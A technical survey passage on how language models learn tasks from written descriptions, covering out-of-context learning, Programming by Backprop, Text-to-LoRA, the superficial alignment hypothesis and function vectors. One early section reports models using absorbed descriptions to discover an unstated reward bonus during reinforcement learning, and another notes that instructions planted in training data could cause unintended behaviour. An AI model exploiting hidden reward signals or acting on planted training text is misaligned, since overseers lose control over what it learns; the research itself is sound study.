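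After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 averaged at most 6% across the seven tasks, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Adding demonstrations from three other chatbots whose tasks were not in the test did not help without the paraphrases.

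Remembering a description was easier than acting on it. Even the smallest models learned to state a chatbot's task when asked, but the ability to perform the task improved more with size. Models also did worse when they had to combine two documents. If the prompt mentioned only the company that made Pangolin, the model had to recall both who made Pangolin and what Pangolin does, and the best model scored 9%. With one wording of the prompt, though, GPT-3 answered in German, as Pangolin does, most of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had absorbed both facts.

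A description can matter even if the model rarely acts on it at first, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior the model tries only occasionally. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA-7B, on the chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive review and 10 more for writing in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 training steps, models trained on the Pangolin descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time. Models trained without them never discovered the bonus.

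GPT-3 could already write German and label sentiment, so it only had to learn from the descriptions which task went with each new name. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with no examples in the pretraining data would be a harder test.

### Learning which statements to absorb

Training text also contains false statements, and a model that absorbed every statement equally would learn many wrong instructions. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether a model can learn to absorb some kinds of statement more than others. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages.

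The first stage contained definitions, such as one stating that the alias "xyz" means Cleopatra, and questions and answers about those aliases. Every definition began with a tag, which was one of two random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. The second stage contained only new definitions, with no questions, so the tags were the only clue to which ones were reliable.

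After the second stage, the model answered questions about new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The first stage had therefore changed how the model learned from later text. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that the model learns how to learn as a side effect of ordinary training. The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models.

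The effect also disappeared on some tests when the person's name came before the alias in the definition. On one test, the model absorbed definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. The definitions supplied facts, not procedures, but the results show that earlier training can make a model absorb more from a later statement, which is the effect needed to teach it a task by description.

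### Training a model to run programs it has only read

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to procedures with several steps. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the method for calculating how to change a network's weights during training. Most of their instructions were short Python programs with invented names. One, Blaankle, adds a number to itself and returns the absolute value of the result, so Blaankle of −4 is 8. A model that has only read the program has to produce 8 when given the name and −4.

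The training uses two kinds of text. Let $s$ be the instruction, $c_s$ a context that refers to it without containing it, such as its name, $x$ an input and $y$ the correct output. The declarative loss is low when the model can write out the instruction, and the execution loss is low when it can carry it out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decl}} = -\log p_\theta(s \mid c_s), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exec}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid c_s, x).$$

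The researchers divide the instructions into a practice set, which comes with worked examples, and a test set, which doesn't. They then train the model in one of two orders. With 100 programs in each set, the stages are as follows.

| | Proactive order | Retroactive order |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Code and worked examples for the practice programs | Code for all 200 programs |
| Stage 2 | Code for the test programs | Worked examples for the practice programs |
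| Test | Run the test programs | Run the test programs |

In the proactive order, the model first learns how a program's text relates to its behaviour. If this works, a later change to the weights that makes the model better at writing a program also makes it better at running it. In the retroactive order, the model first memorises programs that it cannot run. Practice on half of them then has to improve its ability to run the others, which is possible because all the programs share weights.

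The experiments covered four kinds of material:

- Random arithmetic: programs that turn one whole number into another, built from loops, conditions and simple operations.
- LeetCode: real problems from a programming website, with 500 for practice and 100 for the test.
- Ciphers: three new variations on standard ciphers, with the LeetCode problems as practice.
- Grammars: 200 artificial grammars, half of them for practice. A grammar might put the verb first and adjectives after nouns, and the model has to write a sentence that obeys it.

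The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and some experiments used GPT-4o.

### What the models could carry out

Before training, Qwen3-14B could run none of the random-arithmetic test programs because it had no information about what the names meant. Training on either stage of the proactive order alone left it with little or no ability to run them. After both stages, it was right 37% of the time.

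The grammar results were similar. Models trained on only one stage did about as well as a program that strings together random words from the vocabulary, while models trained on both stages did far better. The models wrote their sentences without reasoning first, so they could not write down the remembered rules and consult them. On arithmetic, writing out intermediate steps improved accuracy, but models could sometimes give the right answer without them.

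Both results concern new combinations of familiar parts. The random programs all use the same few operations, and the grammars differ only in how a few options, such as word order, are set. Models could also combine two programs they had absorbed separately, applying one to the output of the other. Only GPT-4o could do this without writing out the steps.

The LeetCode results are weaker evidence, because the models could already solve many of the problems before training. The full proactive order still gave the best results. The retroactive order did no better than practice on the worked examples alone, so the memorised code for the test problems apparently added nothing.

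In the retroactive order, results depended heavily on the method used in the second stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked examples, which it tended to memorise at first. In reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for generating correct answers, and its ability to run the test programs improved faster and further. A third method, which learns from good and bad answers prepared in advance, fell between the two in a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come partly from the model producing wrong answers and having them marked down, and partly from it learning from its own current answers.

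Models absorbed arithmetic programs better from code than from English descriptions written by GPT-4o, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Cook and colleagues suggest that this is because English is wordier and more ambiguous, or because pretraining on code makes programs easier to carry out. The main results come from Python and formal grammar rules, so they probably overstate what the same models could have absorbed from ordinary written guidelines.

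Varying the request was also essential. The training text used 20 ways of asking for a program, and the chatbot experiment had likewise needed paraphrases. But each arithmetic program appeared only five times, compared with 300 versions of each chatbot description. The first stage probably explains much of this difference, because it gave the model a hundred programs from which to learn how instructions relate to behaviour.

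### One instruction for a hundred examples

To compare an absorbed instruction with examples, Cook and colleagues put Qwen3-14B through the first proactive stage, then taught it a new arithmetic program by training it on either the program's code or examples of the program being run. Training on the code worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples, or better.

This equivalence between programs and examples resembles the effective sample sizes for instructions in prompts, and it needs similar caution. This model averaged only 37% accuracy after absorbing programs, so if 100 examples did no better, it learned the programs poorly from examples too.

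The method also requires a first stage of training, which used 100 practice programs with 30 worked examples each, or 3,000 examples, before the model could learn much from code alone. If every later instruction saves 100 examples, it takes about 30 new programs to make up for those 3,000. This estimate is rough because the models trained on examples had also been through the first stage and might have needed more examples without it. The method suits someone with many similar procedures to teach.

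A separate first stage may be unnecessary if the instructions appear often enough. When Cook and colleagues mixed all the training data together for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and repeated each test program more often, accuracy approached that of the two-stage method. They suggest that early repetitions are wasted because the model has not yet learned how code relates to behaviour. Pretraining text also mixes instructions with examples and repeats popular procedures many times, so models may absorb some instructions without anyone planning it. Cook and colleagues see a safety risk, since instructions in training data could cause unintended behaviour.

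### Correcting skewed examples

The cipher experiment tested whether a rule can correct for an unbalanced set of examples. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". Web pages contain far more examples of some shifts, especially 13, than of others. The researchers copied this imbalance in their demonstrations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either the demonstrations or the cipher's code.

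After GPT-4o was trained on the demonstrations, its accuracy depended heavily on the shift. After training on the code, its accuracy varied much less, because the code applies the same procedure to every shift. Training on both gave the best results, because the code limited the bias from the demonstrations while the demonstrations gave the model practice in carrying out the code. The test covered only three ciphers, but it agrees with the evidence from prompts that instructions and examples work well together.

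### The gap between reading and remembering

Models in all these experiments ran programs more reliably when the code was in the prompt, partly because they could look up the details there instead of having to recall them correctly. Models also use information less flexibly when they learn it through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in the prompt and through fine-tuning.

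One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. A sentence might state that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, and the question would be who directed that film. With all the sentences in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost never right, although guessing at random among the four names would have given 25% accuracy. The training text also included another group of celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always favoured those names because it had been trained to write them at the end of a sentence. The near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as missing knowledge.

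A model that has learned to go from a name to a description may be unable to go from the description to the name. The declarative loss trains the model to produce a program when given its name, which is also what it must do at test time. Real documents often mention procedures and their uses in the opposite order, so a model trained on them may fail to recall a procedure when it would be useful.

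The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a set of 110 categories with invented names, arranged like animals and objects in the real world. Fine-tuned models could answer some reversed questions about them, perhaps because other facts in the training text led to the same answer. Prompting still worked better overall, but neither method did well on a category about which the model had learned only one fact. A smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse with the information in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

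Expanding the fine-tuning data can close much of the gap. The researchers put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as one with the documents in its prompt, and sometimes better. The paraphrases in the chatbot experiment may have helped for the same reason, by giving the model the same content in several forms.

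A preliminary experiment tested a model on "derivatoids", a made-up version of derivatives in calculus with rules such as changing $b^x$ into $x^b$ and the sine function into "meep". The model saw only examples, not the rules. With few examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them, while additional examples mainly helped fine-tuning. Because the experiment did not test instructions, the evidence comparing instructions in prompts with instructions in weights still comes mostly from Cook and colleagues' work.

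### Turning a description directly into weights

Another approach uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the weight changes, as one of Deb and colleagues' methods did. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021), an early example, used a hypernetwork to produce small extra modules for a pretrained model.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, applied the idea to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning with few new numbers. LoRA leaves a layer's weights $W$ as they are and adds the product of two thin matrices:

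$$W' = W + AB.$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $A$ has 8 columns and $B$ has 8 rows, together they contain only 65,536. Text-to-LoRA generates this small addition, called an adapter, from a description in a single step.

The hypernetwork can learn either to reproduce previously trained adapters or to generate adapters that make the model answer correctly. Charakorn and colleagues found that the second method generalised better and that training on more tasks improved results on unseen ones.

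In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) later retrained the system on 479 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with 128 descriptions of each. They applied the adapters to Mistral-7B-Instruct and tested it on ten benchmarks outside the training data, covering science questions, common sense, mathematics and programming. The table combines their results for the trained adapters with the original study's figures for the other methods.

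| Method | Average score on ten unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.8 |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6 |
| Three demonstrations in the prompt | 61.0 |
| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 65.4 |
| Text-to-LoRA: an adapter generated from the description | 66.4 |
| Hyperdecoders: an adapter generated for each input | 67.3 |

Text-to-LoRA, which turns a task description into adapter weights, scored 5.8 points higher than putting the same kind of description in the prompt. But nearly all of this advantage came from training on the 479 tasks. A single adapter used for every benchmark scored only one point lower than Text-to-LoRA, and Abdalla and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. Hyperdecoders did slightly better than both by adapting to each input instead of to a task description.

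Charakorn and colleagues found that scores fell when the description did not match the task, so the description did affect which adapter the hypernetwork produced. However, a wrong description can lower scores even when the right one adds little beyond general training.

The comparison with supervised learning is also less favourable in the later study. *LoRA Adapters On Tap* reports that the original Text-to-LoRA averaged 73.9% on eight of the benchmarks, close to the 75.8% for adapters trained on the benchmarks themselves. Abdalla and colleagues' scores for the same eight average 71.9% and 75.9%, respectively. Most of that four-point gap comes from HellaSwag, the sentence-ending task, where Text-to-LoRA scored 64.9% and the trained adapter 87.9%. Mistral could already attempt all these tasks, so the results show how well a description can specialise a model, but not whether it can teach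 the model a new procedure.

A model can be given an instruction through both its weights and its prompt. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024), a hypernetwork used the task definition and demonstrations from Super-NaturalInstructions to generate weights that adapted a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The adapted model did much better when its prompt also included the instruction, which suggests that the generated weights had lost some of the details.

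Like the first stage of *Programming by Backprop*, training a hypernetwork takes a lot of compute. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* explains that this training is done once, so that each later adaptation takes little compute. The company has extended the method from task descriptions to factual documents. According to *vSFT* (2026), other researchers have since used it for code repositories and agents' skills. *vSFT* itself uses it to update an agent's weights from a supervisor's spoken or written feedback.

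A model can also absorb written procedures indirectly, by training on solutions produced with them. In *From Execution to Capability* (2026), a stronger model solved scientific problems using written procedures, and a 9-billion-parameter model trained on its solutions. Tested without the procedures, the smaller model solved 20.0% of all the problems, up from 8.75% before training. Training on solutions written without procedures raised the figure to only 13.75%. On the 30 problems held out from development, training on the procedure-guided solutions raised the number solved from one to three, and accuracy on individual steps fell slightly. These numbers are too small to establish that the procedures transferred to new problems.

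## What instruction tuning adds to a pretrained model

A base model tends to continue a request as if it were ordinary text, while an instruction-tuned model carries the request out. Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning creates an ability to learn tasks from descriptions or only elicits abilities the model gained in pretraining. FLAN's translation results suggest elicitation, because the untuned model translated almost as well when given five demonstrations.

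*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines two possible effects of post-training, meaning all training after pretraining. Elicitation raises the probability of behaviours the model could already reach, and creation adds to the behaviours it can reach. The training method doesn't determine which one occurs. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may give a model behaviours it would not have produced on its own, and reinforcement learning may only amplify existing behaviours if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

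### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known version of the elicitation view. It proposes that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches the model which format to use with people. The paper calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough for this training.

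"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Of the examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other, now old, assistants. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples using other researchers' method.

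The researchers checked some responses themselves and found that 44 of 50 met the requirements of the prompt. Of 20 responses to prompts whose format was unlike anything in the 1,000 fine-tuning examples, such as a request for a stand-up routine, 16 met the requirements. The pretraining text, however, surely contained stand-up comedy.

LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to become a pleasant assistant, but weaker evidence about where capabilities come from. The five models compared did not include the untuned LLaMA, so the study did not measure what the 1,000 examples added. Raters also judged whole responses to everyday requests, where style matters a lot.

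### Gains from more training data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with right and wrong answers instead. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples or so of a task. The tasks were mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions and answering questions that take two steps. Scores kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

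$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the score and $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, for example, each doubling of the data would raise the score by about 19%. The pattern has to end somewhere, since no score can exceed 100%, but it had not ended at the sizes they tested.

They also compared two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task being tested.

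| Test | Accuracy after LIMA's examples | Accuracy after examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Two-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% |

GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the mathematics problems and preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24%. It apparently rewarded a chatty style even when the answer was wrong. Preference ratings like those in the LIMA study can therefore hide large differences in ability.

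The researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to see what improved with more data. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling. In mathematics, the total number of mistakes correlated closely with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$), but nearly as closely with formatting errors (0.93), so the correlations add little to the curves.

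Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Their results show that post-training adds more than format, but most of their experiments are ordinary supervised learning on a single task. A model that gets better at school mathematics after training on thousands of mathematics problems has not necessarily become better at learning new tasks from descriptions.

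One of their experiments comes closer to answering that question. They collected 100 news events that took place after Llama 3's pretraining data ended and wrote two-step questions about them, such as "Who is the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 ..." With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, while a model trained on two-step questions about older facts answered 71%. The training had taught the model to use new information, at least in questions of the same form.

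Finlayson and colleagues' experiments with regular expressions are stronger evidence that fine-tuning can create some ability to read instructions. Prompting GPT-3 with the expressions failed, but fine-tuning a much smaller model worked, though only for one small language.

### Instruction following as a side effect

Ordinary requests seem to need far less. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions from LIMA's examples and fine-tuned models on the responses alone. This "response tuning" only makes the responses more probable after an empty prompt, so it provides no information about which response belongs to which instruction. In a blog post with the same title, Hewitt recalls expecting it to produce a nonsense model.

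The researchers also tried fine-tuning on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title or a Python function for a given request. They measured the results with AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two answers to an everyday request is better. They compared each narrowly tuned model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

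| Fine-tuning data | Win rate, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Win rate, OLMo (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without the instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python functions | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still answered some requests in ordinary prose, such as a question about how US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics also gave mostly normal answers, but ended many of them with four hash signs and a number, which is how the mathematics dataset marks final answers. Only the chess model answered nearly everything in the format of its training data, with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that because nearly all games start with one of a few moves, the model learned to begin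 that way whatever the prompt.

If response tuning works, the model must already have some idea of which responses suit which instructions. To test this, the researchers took pairs of instructions and checked whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the other instruction's response:

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{other response} \mid \text{instruction}).$$

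The untuned Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the correct response than to a response to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning therefore did not improve the matching of responses to instructions. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model already assigns a higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to an essay on tax, but it assigns a still higher probability to something else, such as another request for a recipe. Raising the probability of response-like text in general is enough to make the recipe the most likely output.

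### Three rules instead of training

That explains response tuning, but not why poems or mathematics problems should help. Hewitt and colleagues propose that the change from a base model to one that follows instructions is very simple, so that many kinds of training produce it by accident. To show that a simple change can be enough, they left the base model untouched and multiplied its probability for each next word by a factor from a few hand-written rules:

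$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rule gives words a score, and a score of $s$ multiplies a word's odds against an unscored word by $e^s$. There are three rules:

- Raise the score of the symbol that ends the response steadily, from 0 at the start to 15 after 250 tokens.
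- Change the scores of 15 words everywhere. For example, the left angle bracket, which base models copy from the formatting of the prompt, gets −4, so its odds fall by a factor of about 55.
- Subtract 1.5 from any word that the response has already used.

With these rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, about as many as it won after training on mathematics. Removing any one of the three rules lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules depends on the instruction, so any connection between instruction and answer comes from the base model. The rules' success proves only that a simple change can work, and Hewitt doubts that training on a single task teaches a model these particular rules.

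Pretraining may already have included some form of instruction tuning, since many companies now mix such data into it. Nobody outside Meta can rule this out for Llama 2. OLMo produced similar results, and its developers did not intentionally include any instruction-tuning data, although web pages contain plenty of questions with answers.

The win rates also warrant the caution that Raghavendra and colleagues recommend, because a language model judged the answers by preference. AlpacaEval's requests are for familiar things such as advice and recipes. The results are strong evidence that base models can connect such requests with suitable answers, but they don't show that a model trained on poems could follow a page of unusual guidelines. Wang and colleagues found that training on hundreds of tasks made a large difference in following guidelines of that kind.

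### Measuring adaptation in bits

Part of the dispute is about words. LIMA's hypothesis doesn't define "capabilities" or say how few examples count as few. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these terms with a quantity. Let $T$ be a task, with a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

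$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

For solving 90% of school mathematics problems, this program would be very long, because it would have to contain an understanding of English as well as arithmetic. Now let the program use a model with weights $\theta$ for free. The conditional complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

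where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The difference, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many complex tasks of practical interest, a pretrained model makes the remaining program short.

The definition extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Neither measure can be computed in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit on the new measure, since the shortest such program can't be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways, each based on an earlier argument for the hypothesis.

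One kind of program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then does the task. Another contains the weights of a small adapter, such as a LoRA, and attaches it to the model. The last kind contains only a prompt, with a few examples and sometimes an explanation of the task. A program's length includes the Python script and everything stored with it, but not the standard software libraries.

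The programs use the model itself to compress the text they store. A text then takes about $-\log_2 p_\theta(\text{text})$ bits, so the better the model predicts it, the less space it takes. If the model gives each token of a 100-token instruction a probability of one in eight, the instruction takes only about 300 bits. In this sense, an instruction is a very short program for a model that predicts English well.

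### What 151 kilobytes can do

The researchers tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. At least 2,080 of those bits were the Python script, so fewer than 300 bytes described the task. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

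Raising the largest model's GSM8K score by another six points, to 78.4%, took a program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes), about 275 times as long as the 545-byte program. Even longer programs hardly helped. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, stored examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

This largely reconciles LIMA with its critics. A few hundred bytes can unlock most of a model's performance, while the last few points take hundreds of times as many, so a performance curve that keeps rising doesn't refute the hypothesis unless the hypothesis requires the highest possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues included $\delta$ in the definition for this reason.

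Counting total bits also corrects the impression given by some earlier measures. One method compresses the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that is still 3 billion bits, about 100 times the roughly 30 million that the whole GSM8K training set takes.

The study then compared models before and after post-training. The table gives the best score the researchers reached with the pretrained models and the length of the program they used to reach it.

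| Pretrained model and task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 billion), school mathematics | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion), instructions with checkable rules | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3, school mathematics | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference. Post-training therefore shortened the necessary program by a factor of hundreds in one case and millions in another. The researchers see this as a precise version of the idea that post-training draws out what the model learned in pretraining.

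The post-training data for both models included material made for these same two benchmarks, which could explain part of the drop. The researchers also ran translation and inference tests to separate this effect. The best scores also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on mathematics. Either the search missed better programs for the pretrained model, or post-training added something it lacked.

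### What program length leaves open

A short program can take a lot of training to find. The researchers count the length of the final program but not the search that produced it, and they trained their mathematics adapters on up to 395,000 examples. Similarly, post-training can be a large operation even when it leaves little for a user to add. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, or about 180 gigabytes.

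The definition also sets no maximum program length or minimum score for adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled threshold, so they report the whole curve. They also could not measure how complex the tasks are without a model, so they have to assume that school mathematics is complex.

The biggest limitation of program length as a measure of learning from descriptions is that a short program can either select an old ability or specify a new task. The seventeen or so rules for Zimmerman and colleagues' digit code would probably fit in a few kilobytes, but a model that follows them is doing something it is unlikely to have done before. "Translate into French" is even shorter and only selects a familiar ability. A short program is therefore compatible with the view that models learn new tasks from descriptions, as long as the parts of the task are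 familiar.

### Looking inside the model

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions layer by layer. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the internal activity of the two versions was nearly identical up to layer 56, then diverged sharply in the last few layers.

Instruction tuning seems to change a model's style without changing its knowledge. But the layers that change most are not necessarily the most useful ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with about 28% for a standard LoRA applied to all layers. Training only the top or bottom layers made results worse.

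A more direct approach is to find the activity inside the model that represents the task and check whether instructions and demonstrations produce the same representation. If they do, instruction tuning might only have to connect instructions to the mechanism the model already uses for demonstrations. Otherwise, instruction tuning has probably built or strengthened a separate mechanism.

### How to extract a function vector

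Function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024, are one way to look for a model's representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. They come from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. A model with a few billion parameters has hundreds of these heads.

The researchers first give the model prompts with several demonstrations, such as Japan paired with Tokyo, followed by a new country. They keep the prompts that the model answers correctly and record the output of every attention head at the last token, just before the answer. For each head $a$, they average these outputs over the prompts to get $\bar a_t$, where $t$ is the task. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one country and keeps what the prompts have in common.

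Next they need to know which heads matter. They shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that Japan might go with Paris, which gives a prompt $\tilde p$ that no longer shows the task. Then they run the model on $\tilde p$ while replacing the output of one head with its average, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

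The heads with the largest effects across many tasks form a set $A$, usually of 20 heads. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar a_t.$$

Finally, the researchers add $v_t$ to the model's activity about a third of the way through its layers, while the model reads a prompt containing only "Egypt". If the model answers "Cairo", the vector has conveyed the task without any demonstrations.

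### Different heads for instructions and demonstrations

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to instructions. Shuffling demonstrations has no direct equivalent for instructions, so they replaced each instruction with text that contained no information about the task: strings of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They tested about 50 simple tasks, mostly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

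Adding the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions or demonstrations from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the representation to be too spread out for a few attention heads to capture because people can word an instruction in many ways.

The heads that carried instructions were mostly different from those that carried demonstrations. Of the top 20 heads for each form, seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter models. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms partly overlap. Individual heads also had smaller effects for instructions, which suggests that instructions involve more of the network.

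Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone, as expected if they carry different information. This evidence is not very strong, because in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

Heads found with instructions were fairly useful for building a vector from demonstrations, but heads found with demonstrations were less useful for building one from instructions. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that learning from demonstrations is more basic to language models than learning from instructions.

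### Instruction vectors before and after post-training

Demonstration vectors worked well in base models, but instruction vectors were much more effective after post-training. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage, instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on people's preferences between responses. A last stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. However, instruction vectors also worked in the 3-billion-parameter base Llama. They did badly in the 8-billion-parameter one, partly because they were added a third of the way through the model, which was a poor place for them.

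The researchers then added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. This raised accuracy nearly to the level of the post-trained versions in three base models, but had little or no effect in the Llama 3.2 models. A base model could thus do the task when given a suitable vector, but was bad at producing one from an instruction.

That suggests post-training does something between eliciting abilities and creating them. For these tasks, pretraining supplies the ability to name a capital or find an antonym, and post-training improves the step from the words of an instruction to the activity that triggers that ability. Post-training did not seem to do this by sending instructions through the demonstration heads, since the number of heads shared between instructions and demonstrations was the same in base and post-trained models. However, the tasks are too simple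 and familiar to show whether post-training also helps a model assemble a new procedure from a description.

### The case for a common representation

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a common representation may exist that their method did not find. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead looked for one by translating the output of each head directly into the words it made most likely. For some heads, these words describe the task. When the task is to name Japan's capital, one such head in an 8-billion-parameter Llama produces words like "cities" and "towns", whether the prompt contains an instruction or demonstrations.

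Across 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of these heads. The criterion was lenient, since a head counted if, in at least 10% of prompts, one of its ten most likely words was on a list of terms for the task. But the researchers also copied the heads' average activity into prompts that contained only the input. Activity from instructions and from demonstrations improved accuracy by similar amounts, while activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not improve it.

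The strength of this activity also helps explain why a model can succeed with one wording and fail with another. For example, when asked who manufactured the Bluesmobile, a model sometimes named the film the car appears in, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of Dodge. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated the shared heads more weakly on average, and strengthening the heads' activity corrected some of those answers.

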